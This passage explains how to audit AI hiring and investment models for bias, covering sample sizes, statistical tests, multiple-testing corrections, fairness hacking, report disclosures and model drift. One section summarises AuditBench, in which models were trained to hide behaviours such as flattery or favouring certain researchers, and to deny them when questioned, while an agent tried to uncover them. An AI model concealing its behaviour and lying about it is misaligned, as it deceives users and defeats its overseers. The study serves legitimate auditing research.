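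Nghiem and colleagues then had two judge models rate each applicant's fit. When the judges read only the evaluative sentence, no group did noticeably better than another. But with a pass mark of 6 out of 10, changing the name changed the decision in 8.8% of comparisons for one judge and 10.2% for the other. When the judges read the résumé itself, the figures were 5.6% and 2.9%. Comparing group averages would not reveal this instability. Most of the cases with large changes also changed a lot when the researchers ran the same name twice, so the names mainly amplified instability that was already there. An auditor can therefore find many of the fragile cases with little extra work by submitting some applications twice.

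Race and gender need separate tests. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), changing race produced significant differences in one model's résumé summaries in 16.76% of tests, but changing gender rarely did so for any model.

The dialect test checks how the product treats its users, rather than the people it assesses. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* that a model could treat every job applicant equally and still give some of its users hedged or thinner advice. A good result on one test therefore can't replace the other test. Both versions of a request must ask for the same thing, in different dialects. Abeliuk and colleagues recommend choosing the measures in advance, such as whether an answer covers every item on a checklist. Their case study varied Chilean names rather than dialects, so it supports the general approach more than this particular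 test.

### How many applications the audit needs

The auditor wants to be able to detect a gap of two points. Suppose first that the two groups consist of different people, as they do in an employer's records. The usual formula for the number of applications per group is:

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shortlisting rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit 80% power, meaning that it would detect a gap of this size four times in five. For rates of 51% and 49%:

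> n = 7.84 × 0.4998 ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 9,800 applications per group

Matched pairs need far fewer, because most of the variation between applicants cancels out. If s is the share of pairs that split, with one application shortlisted and the other rejected, and d is the gap:

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s − d²) ÷ d²
>
> With s = 6% and d = 2 points: n = 7.84 × 0.0596 ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 1,170 pairs

That is 2,340 applications in total instead of 19,600.

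The 6% is realistic for GPT-3.5-turbo, the model with the 2.12-point gap, because Gao and colleagues found that 5.8% of its pairs split. For Llama-3.1-8B they found 15.2%, which would raise the requirement to almost 3,000 pairs. An auditor can estimate the share with a pilot of a few hundred pairs. The size of the gap matters even more, because detecting a gap of one point instead of two takes about 4,700 pairs.

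After collecting the decisions, the auditor can apply McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues used. If b pairs split in favour of group A and c in favour of group B, the test statistic is:

> χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

A χ² value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If 70 of 1,170 pairs split, the test would detect a gap at 44 to 26 (χ² = 4.13) but not at 43 to 27 (χ² = 3.21).

These formulas treat every pair as independent, but decisions about the same job posting tend to resemble each other. Gao and colleagues made four pairs for each posting, so they also calculated intervals by resampling whole postings. If an auditor plans to use ten pairs per posting and the correlation between their results is 0.05, the audit needs 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as many pairs, or about 1,700.

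The matched pairs also produce 2,340 summaries at no extra cost, but people have to read them. By the same formula, about 275 pairs of summaries are enough to detect a five-point gap in the share that readers call dismissive, if 9% of pairs split. The auditor in this example has readers judge 400 pairs. With two readers per summary, each taking one minute, the reading takes about 27 hours and is probably the most expensive part of the audit.

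### Choosing queries with a surrogate

Two methods from 2026 can help when queries are scarce. BAFA, which *Audit Me If You Can* introduced in January, uses the answers so far to choose the next queries. It estimates a gap in AUC. For a hiring model, a group's AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen qualified member scores higher than a randomly chosen unqualified one. The method works as follows:

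1. The auditor assembles a large pool of cases with known correct answers and sends a small, balanced sample to the audited model.
2. The auditor trains two surrogates to reproduce the model's answers approximately. One makes the gap between groups as large as those answers allow, and the other makes it as small as they allow.
3. These two gaps form an interval. If it is narrow enough, the auditor stops and reports its midpoint.
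4. Otherwise, the auditor queries the cases on which the two surrogates disagree most, then returns to the second step.

The researchers counted how many queries it took to bring the average error below 0.02. For a hate-speech detector they had deliberately biased, BAFA needed 144 queries and stratified random sampling needed 5,956. For GPT-4.1-mini, which guessed people's occupations from short biographies, the numbers were 340 and 1,748. The advantage was much smaller at an error of 0.05, with 148 queries against 212. In the first 100 to 120 queries to GPT-4.1-mini, BAFA did worse than simple sampling.

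The method saves queries but uses a lot of computing power, because the auditor must retrain the surrogates every round. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with its aim of helping auditors with few resources. The true gap also fell outside the interval more often for GPT-4.1-mini than for the hate-speech detector, so an auditor of a large commercial model should not treat the interval as a guarantee.

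BAFA would make sense for the hiring product if the vendor allowed only a few hundred queries and experts had already judged which applicants were qualified. The auditor could not reuse BAFA's queries for McNemar's test without adjustment, because BAFA selects unusual cases by design.

### Pooling results from several auditors

If several employers use the product, each could test it on its own applications and share the results. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* proposed AUDITOPUS in October, which is designed for this. In each round, every auditor sends a fixed number of queries and passes on four running totals: how many people it has tested from each group and how many in each group got a favourable decision.

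An auditor who secretly works for the vendor could make the totals up. Discarding unusual reports is a poor defence, because an honest auditor with unusual applicants would also stand out. AUDITOPUS instead compares each auditor's new figures with the same auditor's earlier ones:

> weight = 1 ÷ (1 + S)²

S is the number of standard deviations between the new figures and the earlier pattern, capped at 8. Suppose an auditor has been reporting that half of group A got a favourable decision, and then reports 150 out of 150. That is about 12 standard deviations away, so S is 8 and the new figures get a weight of 1/81.

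The researchers tested this with language models that guessed occupations or flagged toxic comments. In the occupation tests, 20 honest auditors worked with 1 to 19 dishonest ones, who tried to make an unfair model pass. Without a defence, the dishonest auditors succeeded in 97% of audits. AUDITOPUS cut this to 3% and reduced the average error in the gap from 15.8 to 3.4 percentage points. Two standard methods for limiting the influence of outliers let 24% and 41% of the attacks succeed. All of AUDITOPUS's failures in these tests involved a model with a true gap of 6.3 points, close to the five-point limit.

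The simulated cheats were caught because they adjusted their figures in every round. An auditor who told the same lie throughout would look consistent. If such auditors supplied a fifth of the data for each group and always reported equal rates, a true gap of six points would appear as about 4.8, below the limit. According to the paper, steady attackers can evade checks of this kind but lose the ability to react to honest reports. An auditor joining a pool would therefore still want to know who pays the other members.

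### When the tools disagree

Suppose the audit of the hiring product is complete, with these illustrative results:

| What the auditor compared | Pairs | Gap | 95% interval | Within two points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants shortlisted | 1,170 | 0.2 points | −1.2 to 1.6 | Yes |
| Share of summaries that readers call dismissive | 400 | 5.0 points | 2.1 to 7.9 | No |
| Share of the assistant's answers that omit a required item | 1,200 | 0.5 points | −0.6 to 1.6 | Yes |

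The applications differed only in the name, and the two groups' scores were almost the same. But readers called 10% of the summaries for group B dismissive, compared with 5% for group A.

The gender gap in a model's real outputs can vary with the kind of output measured. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, on 2,484 résumés. The models estimated a salary, listed suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation for each applicant. Every model gave the male versions of résumés a higher average salary estimate, by 1.0% to 2.8%, but the job lists leaned only slightly towards managerial work for men.

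The two versions of each résumé also differed in some descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. To separate the effect of these words from that of gender, the researchers ran a second experiment on 300 résumés with four of the models. When the models played an ordinary recruiter, changing only the name, title and pronouns to male ones raised the salary estimate in three of the four. The same change had almost no detectable effect on how warm or assertive the recommendations made the applicant sound. Unlike in the hiring example, an auditor who checked only the wording would have missed the gap, because it appeared in the numbers.

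Before deciding what to do about a disagreement, the auditor should check that both results are sound. Planting a gap would show whether the score analysis can detect one. The auditor should also look at the 70 pairs that split, 36 in favour of group A and 34 in favour of group B. The gap is tiny because these decisions nearly cancel out, but 6% of decisions still changed with the name. If about 6% also change when the auditor submits the same application twice, the product is erratic and the names may not be causing the changes.

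If the results hold up, the verdict depends on how the auditor combines them:

| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average the gaps | (0.2 + 5.0 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 1.9 points | Pass |
| Let any failure decide | 5.0 points is over the limit | Fail |
| Weight scores 70%, summaries 20%, dialects 10% | 0.14 + 1.0 + 0.05 = 1.2 points | Pass |
| Weight scores 45%, summaries 45%, dialects 10% | 0.09 + 2.25 + 0.05 = 2.4 points | Fail |
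| Report separately | Pass, fail, pass | No single verdict |

**Averaging** is the worst of these rules. A percentage point of shortlisting decisions and a percentage point of dismissive summaries are different things, so their average has no clear meaning. The average is also easy to manipulate. If the vendor persuaded the auditor to add a fourth test with no gap, it would fall from 1.9 to 1.4 points without any change to the product.

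**Weighting** at least requires someone to state how much each harm matters. The employer could argue for a high weight on scores because they alone determine who gets an interview. An applicant might answer that the interviewer reads the summary first. If dialects get 10% of the weight, the product fails once summaries get more than about 37%, and neither side is likely to have a good reason for preferring 35% to 40%. Weighting also lets a good result on one harm offset a bad result on another, which is hard to justify when the harms affect different people.

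**Counting any failed test as an overall failure** avoids that problem and suits a standard that sets a separate limit for each harm. But each added test makes a fair product more likely to fail overall.

**Separate reporting** keeps the most information and is the most useful to the vendor, which can see that it needs to fix the summaries but not the scoring. But a regulator who must approve or reject the product still needs a rule. It is probably best to report every result separately and, if someone needs a single verdict, to fail the product if it fails any test after correcting for the number of tests. The auditor should commit to this rule before seeing any results, because afterwards someone may favor a different rule for the verdict it gives.

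The auditor could also test whether the summaries affect decisions by showing recruiters one summary from each pair and asking whom they would invite. In Nghiem and colleagues' simulation, the wording of the evaluative sentence influenced judge models even when they could read the rest of the summary. No one in that experiment was a professional recruiter, so the auditor would have to test this with recruiters.

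### Correcting for many tests

If each test wrongly flags a fair product 5% of the time, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

> 3 tests: 1 − 0.95³ = 14%
>
> 20 tests: 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

An audit that compares four pairs of groups on five measures already involves 20 tests. Keita and colleagues ran 555 salary tests for each of the two roles the models played. If none of the differences had been real, about 28 tests in each role would still have been significant by chance.

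The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models for racial bias, so their corrected level was 0.05 ÷ 14, or about 0.0036. Grok-4.1-fast (p = 0.019) and Gemini-2.5-flash (p = 0.041) had appeared to favour Black names, but neither gap was significant at the corrected level.

The Bonferroni correction makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it can miss real differences. Keita and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1 ÷ m, the second with 0.05 × 2 ÷ m and so on, where m is the number of tests. The largest p-value that falls within its limit counts as a finding, along with all the smaller ones.

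Suppose the five smallest p-values from 20 tests are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.03 and 0.04. Without a correction, all five are significant at the 0.05 level. Bonferroni sets a limit of 0.0025 for every test, so only the first remains significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg limits for the five are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and 0.0125, so the first three remain significant. Bonferroni suits an audit in which a single failure can decide the verdict. When the audit is a search for problems that someone will investigate further, Benjamini-Hochberg is more suitable.

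A Bonferroni correction for three tests also changes the hiring product's result, from a failure to "insufficient information". The evidence of a gap in dismissive summaries (p = 0.0015) remains strong after correction, but the corrected interval runs from 1.5 to 8.5 points, so the auditor can no longer conclude that the gap exceeds two points. The auditor still has 770 unread pairs of summaries. If the rates stayed the same, reading 200 of them would narrow the interval to between 2.1 and 7.9 points and change the result back to a failure. An auditor who decides to read more after seeing a borderline result should disclose that decision, and it is better to plan for a second batch from the start.

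Correcting the significance level for 20 tests means the auditor would need about 2,230 matched pairs, instead of 1,170, to detect the same two-point gap in scores. That is a good reason to drop any test that does not correspond to a harm on the list.

### Whether more tools help

A new tool is useful only if the auditor uses its results well. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) tested this with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. An AI agent questioned each model and made up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model in the ordinary way, and in most of the 13 set-ups it also had one other tool or set of related tools.

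AuditBench did not test fairness between demographic groups. Its hidden behaviours include flattery, invented citations and a preference for Russia's interests. The behaviour closest to unequal treatment is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while behaving normally with everyone else.

With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many opening passages for the audited model to continue. Some tools lowered the success rate, which fell to 30.9% when the agent could read reports from Petri, the tool in which one model probes another. On the models hardest to audit, nine of the twelve additions lowered the success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

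Sheshadri and colleagues found three reasons why useful evidence did not lead to a correct answer:

- **The agent neglected the tool.** In two thirds of the attempts that offered a basic version of text completion, the agent never used it. The same technique worked much better when a helper model wrote the inputs.
- **The tool distracted the agent.** After reading Petri's reports, the agent asked the audited model about a third as many questions as it otherwise did, and it spent many of them on false leads from the reports.
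- **The agent misread the evidence.** One model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's reports described this directly, but the agent took it for flattery and guessed wrong.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger model or an experienced person might use the same tools better. The study also tested adding one kind of tool at a time, not combining many. Even so, it is good evidence that auditors should judge a tool by whether it improves their conclusions, not just by whether its output contains the answer.

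The lesson applies to some parts of a fairness audit more than others. McNemar's test is hard to neglect or misread once the auditor has the matched decisions. Reading summaries is much closer to the agent's task, because the reader has to notice a pattern that nobody has described in advance. If a sentiment metric has marked all 2,340 summaries as positive, tired readers may stop looking for dismissive ones.

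The auditor can measure this risk by writing 20 dismissive summaries and mixing them with the real ones. If the readers find 18 without seeing the metric's scores but only 11 when they see them, the metric is making the audit worse, and the readers should work without it.

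## Reporting the audit, its choices and its date

Most people who rely on an audit read the report, often only its summary, and never see the data. The auditor of the hiring product has to decide which results go into the summary, which one comes first, and how to describe the tests that found nothing. The vendor may also have a contractual right to remove passages. These choices can change what readers believe about the product even if the numbers stay the same.

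### One audit, opposite headlines

In the worked example, the two groups' shortlisting rates were almost equal, but readers called 10% of group B's summaries dismissive, compared with 5% of group A's. An auditor could report this in several ways:

| What the report leads with | Calculation | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting | 0.2-point gap, inside the two-point limit | "Names make no meaningful difference to who is shortlisted" |
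| Summaries that readers accepted | 90% ÷ 95% = 0.95 | "Summaries easily pass the four-fifths test" |
| Summaries that readers called dismissive | 10% ÷ 5% = 2 | "Group B twice as likely to get a dismissive summary" |

The last two headlines come from the same 800 summaries. One counts the summaries that readers accepted, and the other counts those they did not. Regulators wrote the four-fifths rule for selection rates, so it fits summaries poorly, but someone who reads only the headline would not know that. Printing the raw counts (40 of 400 and 20 of 400) next to any ratio makes it much harder to mislead readers by choosing which outcome to count.

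The choice of test can have the same effect. In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) had five small models summarise 250 invented résumés for a social-work job, each under names typical of four racial or ethnic groups. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference version. Every model scored about equally well for all four groups, and Llama-2-7B had the highest average, so a developer could have published these scores and chosen that model.

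Another language model then read the summaries and decided whom to interview. With Llama-2-7B's summaries, it selected white candidates at a rate about 5% higher than Black or Hispanic candidates, although the résumés were identical. These models are old and no human recruiter took part, so the 5% gap is weak evidence about current products. Still, both results came from the same summaries, and only the gap in selection rates would have worried a customer.

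### Fairness hacking

Meding and Hagendorff (2023) use the term "fairness hacking" for choosing an analysis because it makes a system look fair. They modelled the term on p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one is statistically significant. Someone who hacks a fairness audit may instead want a result that is not significant.

Fairness hacking can keep the metric and change which groups are compared (intra-metric), or keep the groups and change the metric (inter-metric). An example using an American survey of medical spending shows how easy inter-metric hacking is. When a simple model predicted how much care people would use, four of twelve metrics pointed to bias against white people and eight to bias against Black people. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but in a simulation where the model was far less accurate for one group, three of the twelve metrics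 still showed no bias.

Auditors need to justify how many tests they correct for, because a standard correction for multiple tests can be misused to hide a disparity. In the survey data, the racial gap in true-positive rates was 12.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After a Bonferroni correction for testing all 134 yes-or-no attributes in the data, the interval ran from −9.3 to 33.4, which includes zero. An auditor who searched all 134 attributes for a violation should make that correction. But a vendor could also make the racial gap statistically insignificant by adding 133 tests that nobody had requested.

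The practice can be unintentional. Zollo and colleagues had seven models write provocative questions about women, then sent the questions to four chatbots. Llama3-8B looked the worst of the four overall, but the best on the questions that Mistral-7B had written. A developer who used only Mistral-7B's questions would have wrongly concluded, in good faith, that Llama3-8B was the best of the four.

Meding and Hagendorff recommend that auditors choose the groups and metrics before analysing the data, justify the choice, and report the size of each effect with a corrected interval. Eventually, they want auditors to register their plans publicly in advance. They are less sure about publishing every metric, because different metrics express different ideas of fairness and their results may conflict, but a complete list can also expose moral assumptions that a single number hides. A reasonable compromise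 is to lead with the metric chosen in advance and put the others in an appendix, explaining why each gets less weight.

### Reporting every defensible design

Multiverse analysis extends this idea from metrics to the whole design. Psychologists developed it after many published findings failed to replicate. The analyst lists the decisions that could reasonably have been made differently, runs the analysis with every combination of options, and reports the full range of results.

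Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, adapted the method to fairness. Their models predicted from census data whether Americans on low incomes had public health insurance. Nine decisions about how to build a model, such as which features to include, gave 61,440 versions. They then evaluated each version in 28 ways:

> 2 ways to group people by race × 2 ways to treat the smallest groups × 7 choices of whom to test = 28

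The score was the gap between racial groups in true-positive rates or in false-positive rates, whichever was larger, so 0 was best and 1 was worst. For 94.5% of the models, changing only the evaluation moved the score by at least 0.9. One typical model scored 0.64 under the main method and 0 under another.

These figures are extreme partly because some of the 28 methods are bad. When the researchers kept all racial groups separate, the score depended on the largest gap between any two of them. The smallest group made up about 0.01% of the data, so a handful of people could push the score close to 1. Leaving small groups out avoids this but hides how the model treats them, and Simson and colleagues strongly discourage it. A multiverse should contain only designs that the auditor would defend, and choosing them takes judgement.

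The auditor of the hiring product could report all three impact ratios for group B, which were 0.75, 0.89 and 0.60, depending on how the auditor calculated them. A report that gave only the 0.89 would show the product passing the four-fifths rule. Reporting all three would show that the result depends on the definition, and readers could then argue about which definition suits this employer.

These calculations all reuse the same data, so they take almost no extra work. Changing the wording of a prompt requires new queries, and Gan and colleagues found that it can also affect the results. An auditor who can't run every combination can run a random sample of them. In Simson and colleagues' data, 1% of the combinations were enough to identify the most influential design decisions.

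### Results that find nothing and results that go missing

When auditors report a null result, they should state how large a gap the data rule out. The gap of 0.2 points in shortlisting came from 1,170 matched pairs and had an interval from −1.2 to 1.6, which rules out a gap of more than two points. If the auditor had tested only 100 pairs and six had split, three in each direction, the gap would be zero, but the interval would run from −4.8 to 4.8 and a gap of more than two points would still be possible. "We found no significant difference" would be true of both audits.

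Developers who test their own models can also leave results out. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The level of detail on seven topics, including bias, was scored from 0 to 3. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The method accounts for part of this gap, because the researchers searched for outside evaluations topic by topic, while a developer who published nothing on a topic scored zero.

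Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study, and reporting by Google and Anthropic declined similarly. One employee of a for-profit developer said that, in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay". But the average score for bias, which fell to 0.32 for models released in the second quarter of 2025, rose to 1.09 in the third.

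An audited company may have good reasons to remove something from an outside auditor's report, such as protecting trade secrets or applicants' personal data. The auditor can accept such cuts and still mark where each one was made, who asked for it and why. The contract should not let the company remove a result for being unfavourable, because readers of a clean report could not then tell whether the product was fair or the unfavourable results had been cut.

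### Audit Cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for this kind of background information. The researchers based it on 25 earlier papers and interviews with specialists, then compared it with 20 reports on leading AI models published between 2023 and 2025. Auditors can complete a separate card or add the information to an existing report.

| Topic | What the auditor discloses | What the 20 reports contained |
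|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Expertise, experience and background | Expertise in 12, background in 3 |
| Scope | The version tested, what was left out, the intended use, and what would make the results obsolete | Some description of scope in all 20, obsolescence criteria in none |
| Method | The procedure, why it measures the right thing, and how to interpret the scores | Some description in all 20 |
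| Access | How much of the system the auditor could examine, with how much time, money and computing power | Details in 7 |
| Integrity | How the auditor was chosen and paid, conflicts of interest, and non-disclosure agreements | Details in 3 |
| Review | Who checked the work and where to send corrections | Review before publication in 4, a way for the public to respond in 5 |

For all six topics, auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The questions about integrity are partly meant to prevent opinion shopping, in which a company tries several auditors and uses the most favourable one. Even the three reports that covered integrity mostly described the people hired for comparison with the model, not the auditors.

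Laws and company policies do little to fill these gaps. Of the 21 the researchers examined, only eight required or recommended disclosures about integrity, and only two about access. The 20 reports concerned general-purpose models, so the counts may not hold for audits of hiring software, but the same questions apply to those audits.

### Whether disclosure makes an audit objective

Staufer and colleagues scored how fully each report disclosed its process, not how good the process was. A report could get full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. This is a sensible way to score disclosure, but it also shows the limits of disclosure. An auditor who reveals that the vendor paid for the audit still has a reason to please the vendor, and a plan registered in advance can still include the metric the vendor prefers. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders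 may struggle to verify what an auditor discloses.

Disclosure opens an audit to criticism, but this is valuable only if someone can criticise it, as outside researchers did with New York's published audits. For the hiring product, a critic would need the test applications, the product's answers and permission to send new queries, and a list of the auditor's qualifications would be a poor substitute for these.

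If the auditor publishes the test applications, the vendor could adjust the product to pass that particular test. The auditor could instead publish a hash of the file containing the applications, and give the file itself to reviewers whom the vendor does not control. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. It changes if anyone alters the file, so the reviewers could use it to confirm that they had the original.

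The case against disclosure is strongest for small auditors, who may have to take time from testing to fill in forms. But much of the information is already in contracts and software logs, and collecting it during the audit takes less work than collecting it afterwards.

### When the model changes after the audit

Another auditor can repeat an audit only while the audited system still exists. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, using 248,400 requests in total. Each model acted as an investor in a venture capital fund, reading a start-up's pitch and a founder's profile, then deciding whether to invest and how much.

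The profiles differed only in the founder's name and pronouns, which signalled gender and origin, and in the university. Half the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and half a less prestigious university in the same countries. When Facchini returned after a year, little remained of the original set of models:

| Model audited in September 2025 | What had happened by September 2026 |
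|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google had shut it down |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral had retired it |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The hosting company had withdrawn it from the service that Facchini used |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI still offered it under the same name, but its results had changed |

GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities an average of 16,950 euros more in 2025 and 12,966 euros more in 2026. A premium for French names disappeared between the two audits. Together, the nine effects Facchini measured changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). But no single change was significant under the strictest test, which treats the 36 founders' names as the sample instead of the thousands of requests. The evidence is therefore stronger for a change in the overall pattern than for a change in any one effect.

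Facchini also avoids calling the remaining effects stable, because equivalence tests could rule out a change of 0.2 standard deviations for only five of the nine.

The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs with the standard pitch, across models from five companies, but its size ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations. When six models each read six different pitches, the preference was clear in 33 of the 36 combinations. Facchini chose this preference because it was large enough to track over time. Facchini does not claim that it is unfair, since investors may have economic reasons for it.

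Whether DeepSeek's newer model looks more or less biased than the old one depends on which measure is reported. Among founders who received money, the elite premium fell by about two thirds, from 30,435 to 9,403 euros. But the gap in the share of founders who got any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. Counting unfunded founders as zero, the premium more than doubled, from 31,421 to 75,055 euros.

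There are two kinds of drift. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes how it is delivered, such as by altering a safety filter or a default setting. In product drift, the provider withdraws the model or replaces it with another. For instance, since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-4.1's results could reflect either kind, because the 2025 records do not include the model version that answered each request.

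In Facchini's theory of **evidence anchoring**, how long an audit result stays valid depends on whether the bias belongs to one model or a whole class of models, and on who controls changes to the audited model. The preference for elite universities seems to belong to the class, but each measurement describes one model, which its provider can change at any time. The bias can therefore persist after the evidence for it is out of date. This is less of a problem for an organisation that runs a model on its own computers, because the organisation decides when the model changes.

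The study has important limits. Facchini developed the theory after seeing the first two rounds of results. He repeated the test on each model only once, which is too little to show how much results vary when the provider changes nothing. Three of the four comparisons between an old model and its successor span a year, so they mix the effect of the new model with the effect of time.

Regardless of the theory, an audit can still be accepted after the model it tested has been retired. New York accepts a bias audit for a year, but no provider in Facchini's study promised more than six months' notice before retiring a model. In the two cases where Facchini could compare promised and actual notice, Mistral and OpenAI had each promised six months and gave three. None of the public contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same, although large customers may negotiate better terms.

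Facchini proposes that auditors test successive models from a provider as a class and run a new audit when the model changes. Providers would have to announce changes, keep fixed versions stable and identify the model version in every response. Organisations that use the models should keep those records and check both who gets money and how much.

An employer can learn from an audit of a class of models that the next model will probably share a bias, but not whether it will stay within a two-point limit, because the size of the bias varies. Recording the version label isn't enough either. Claude Fable 5.1's elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, although every response carried the same label. Facchini cannot tell whether this was a real change or noise. The hiring product's auditor could therefore also rerun the same 1,170 matched pairs every month, which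 would take little work because the auditor can compare shortlisting decisions without reading the summaries.

### What the report should contain

To repeat the audit and dispute its conclusions, another auditor needs:

1. **The auditor's name, who chose and paid them, and any limits in the contract.** Readers can then look for pressure on the result, including opinion shopping.
2. **The product version, the model version behind each answer, the settings, and the dates of testing.** Without these, a different result could mean either a mistake or a changed product.
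3. **The standard of fairness and who set it.** A critic may accept every number and still reject the threshold.
4. **The original plan, with a dated list of later changes.** This lets readers check whether the auditor chose the groups, metrics or rule for the verdict after seeing the results.
5. **The test applications, prompts and instructions to readers, or a hash and a way for reviewers to inspect them.** Otherwise, a second auditor may get a different result just by asking different questions.
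6. **The individual answers and the labels that people or judge models gave them, without real applicants' personal data.** Other auditors can then try another metric without paying for new queries.
7. **Every test that the auditor ran, including abandoned ones.** Readers need the full number to judge how many findings could be false alarms.
8. **The counts and interval for each result.** These separate strong evidence of a small gap from a test that was too weak to find a large one.
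9. **Any access that the auditee refused and any passage it removed, with the reason.** Readers can then distinguish missing evidence from a good result.
10. **The changes that would end the result's validity, and the date of the next check.** An employer could otherwise use old figures to vouch for a product that nobody has tested.
11. **An address for objections, and any disagreements that remain between the auditor, the vendor and the applicants consulted.** Later auditors can start with the disputed points instead of having to rediscover them.
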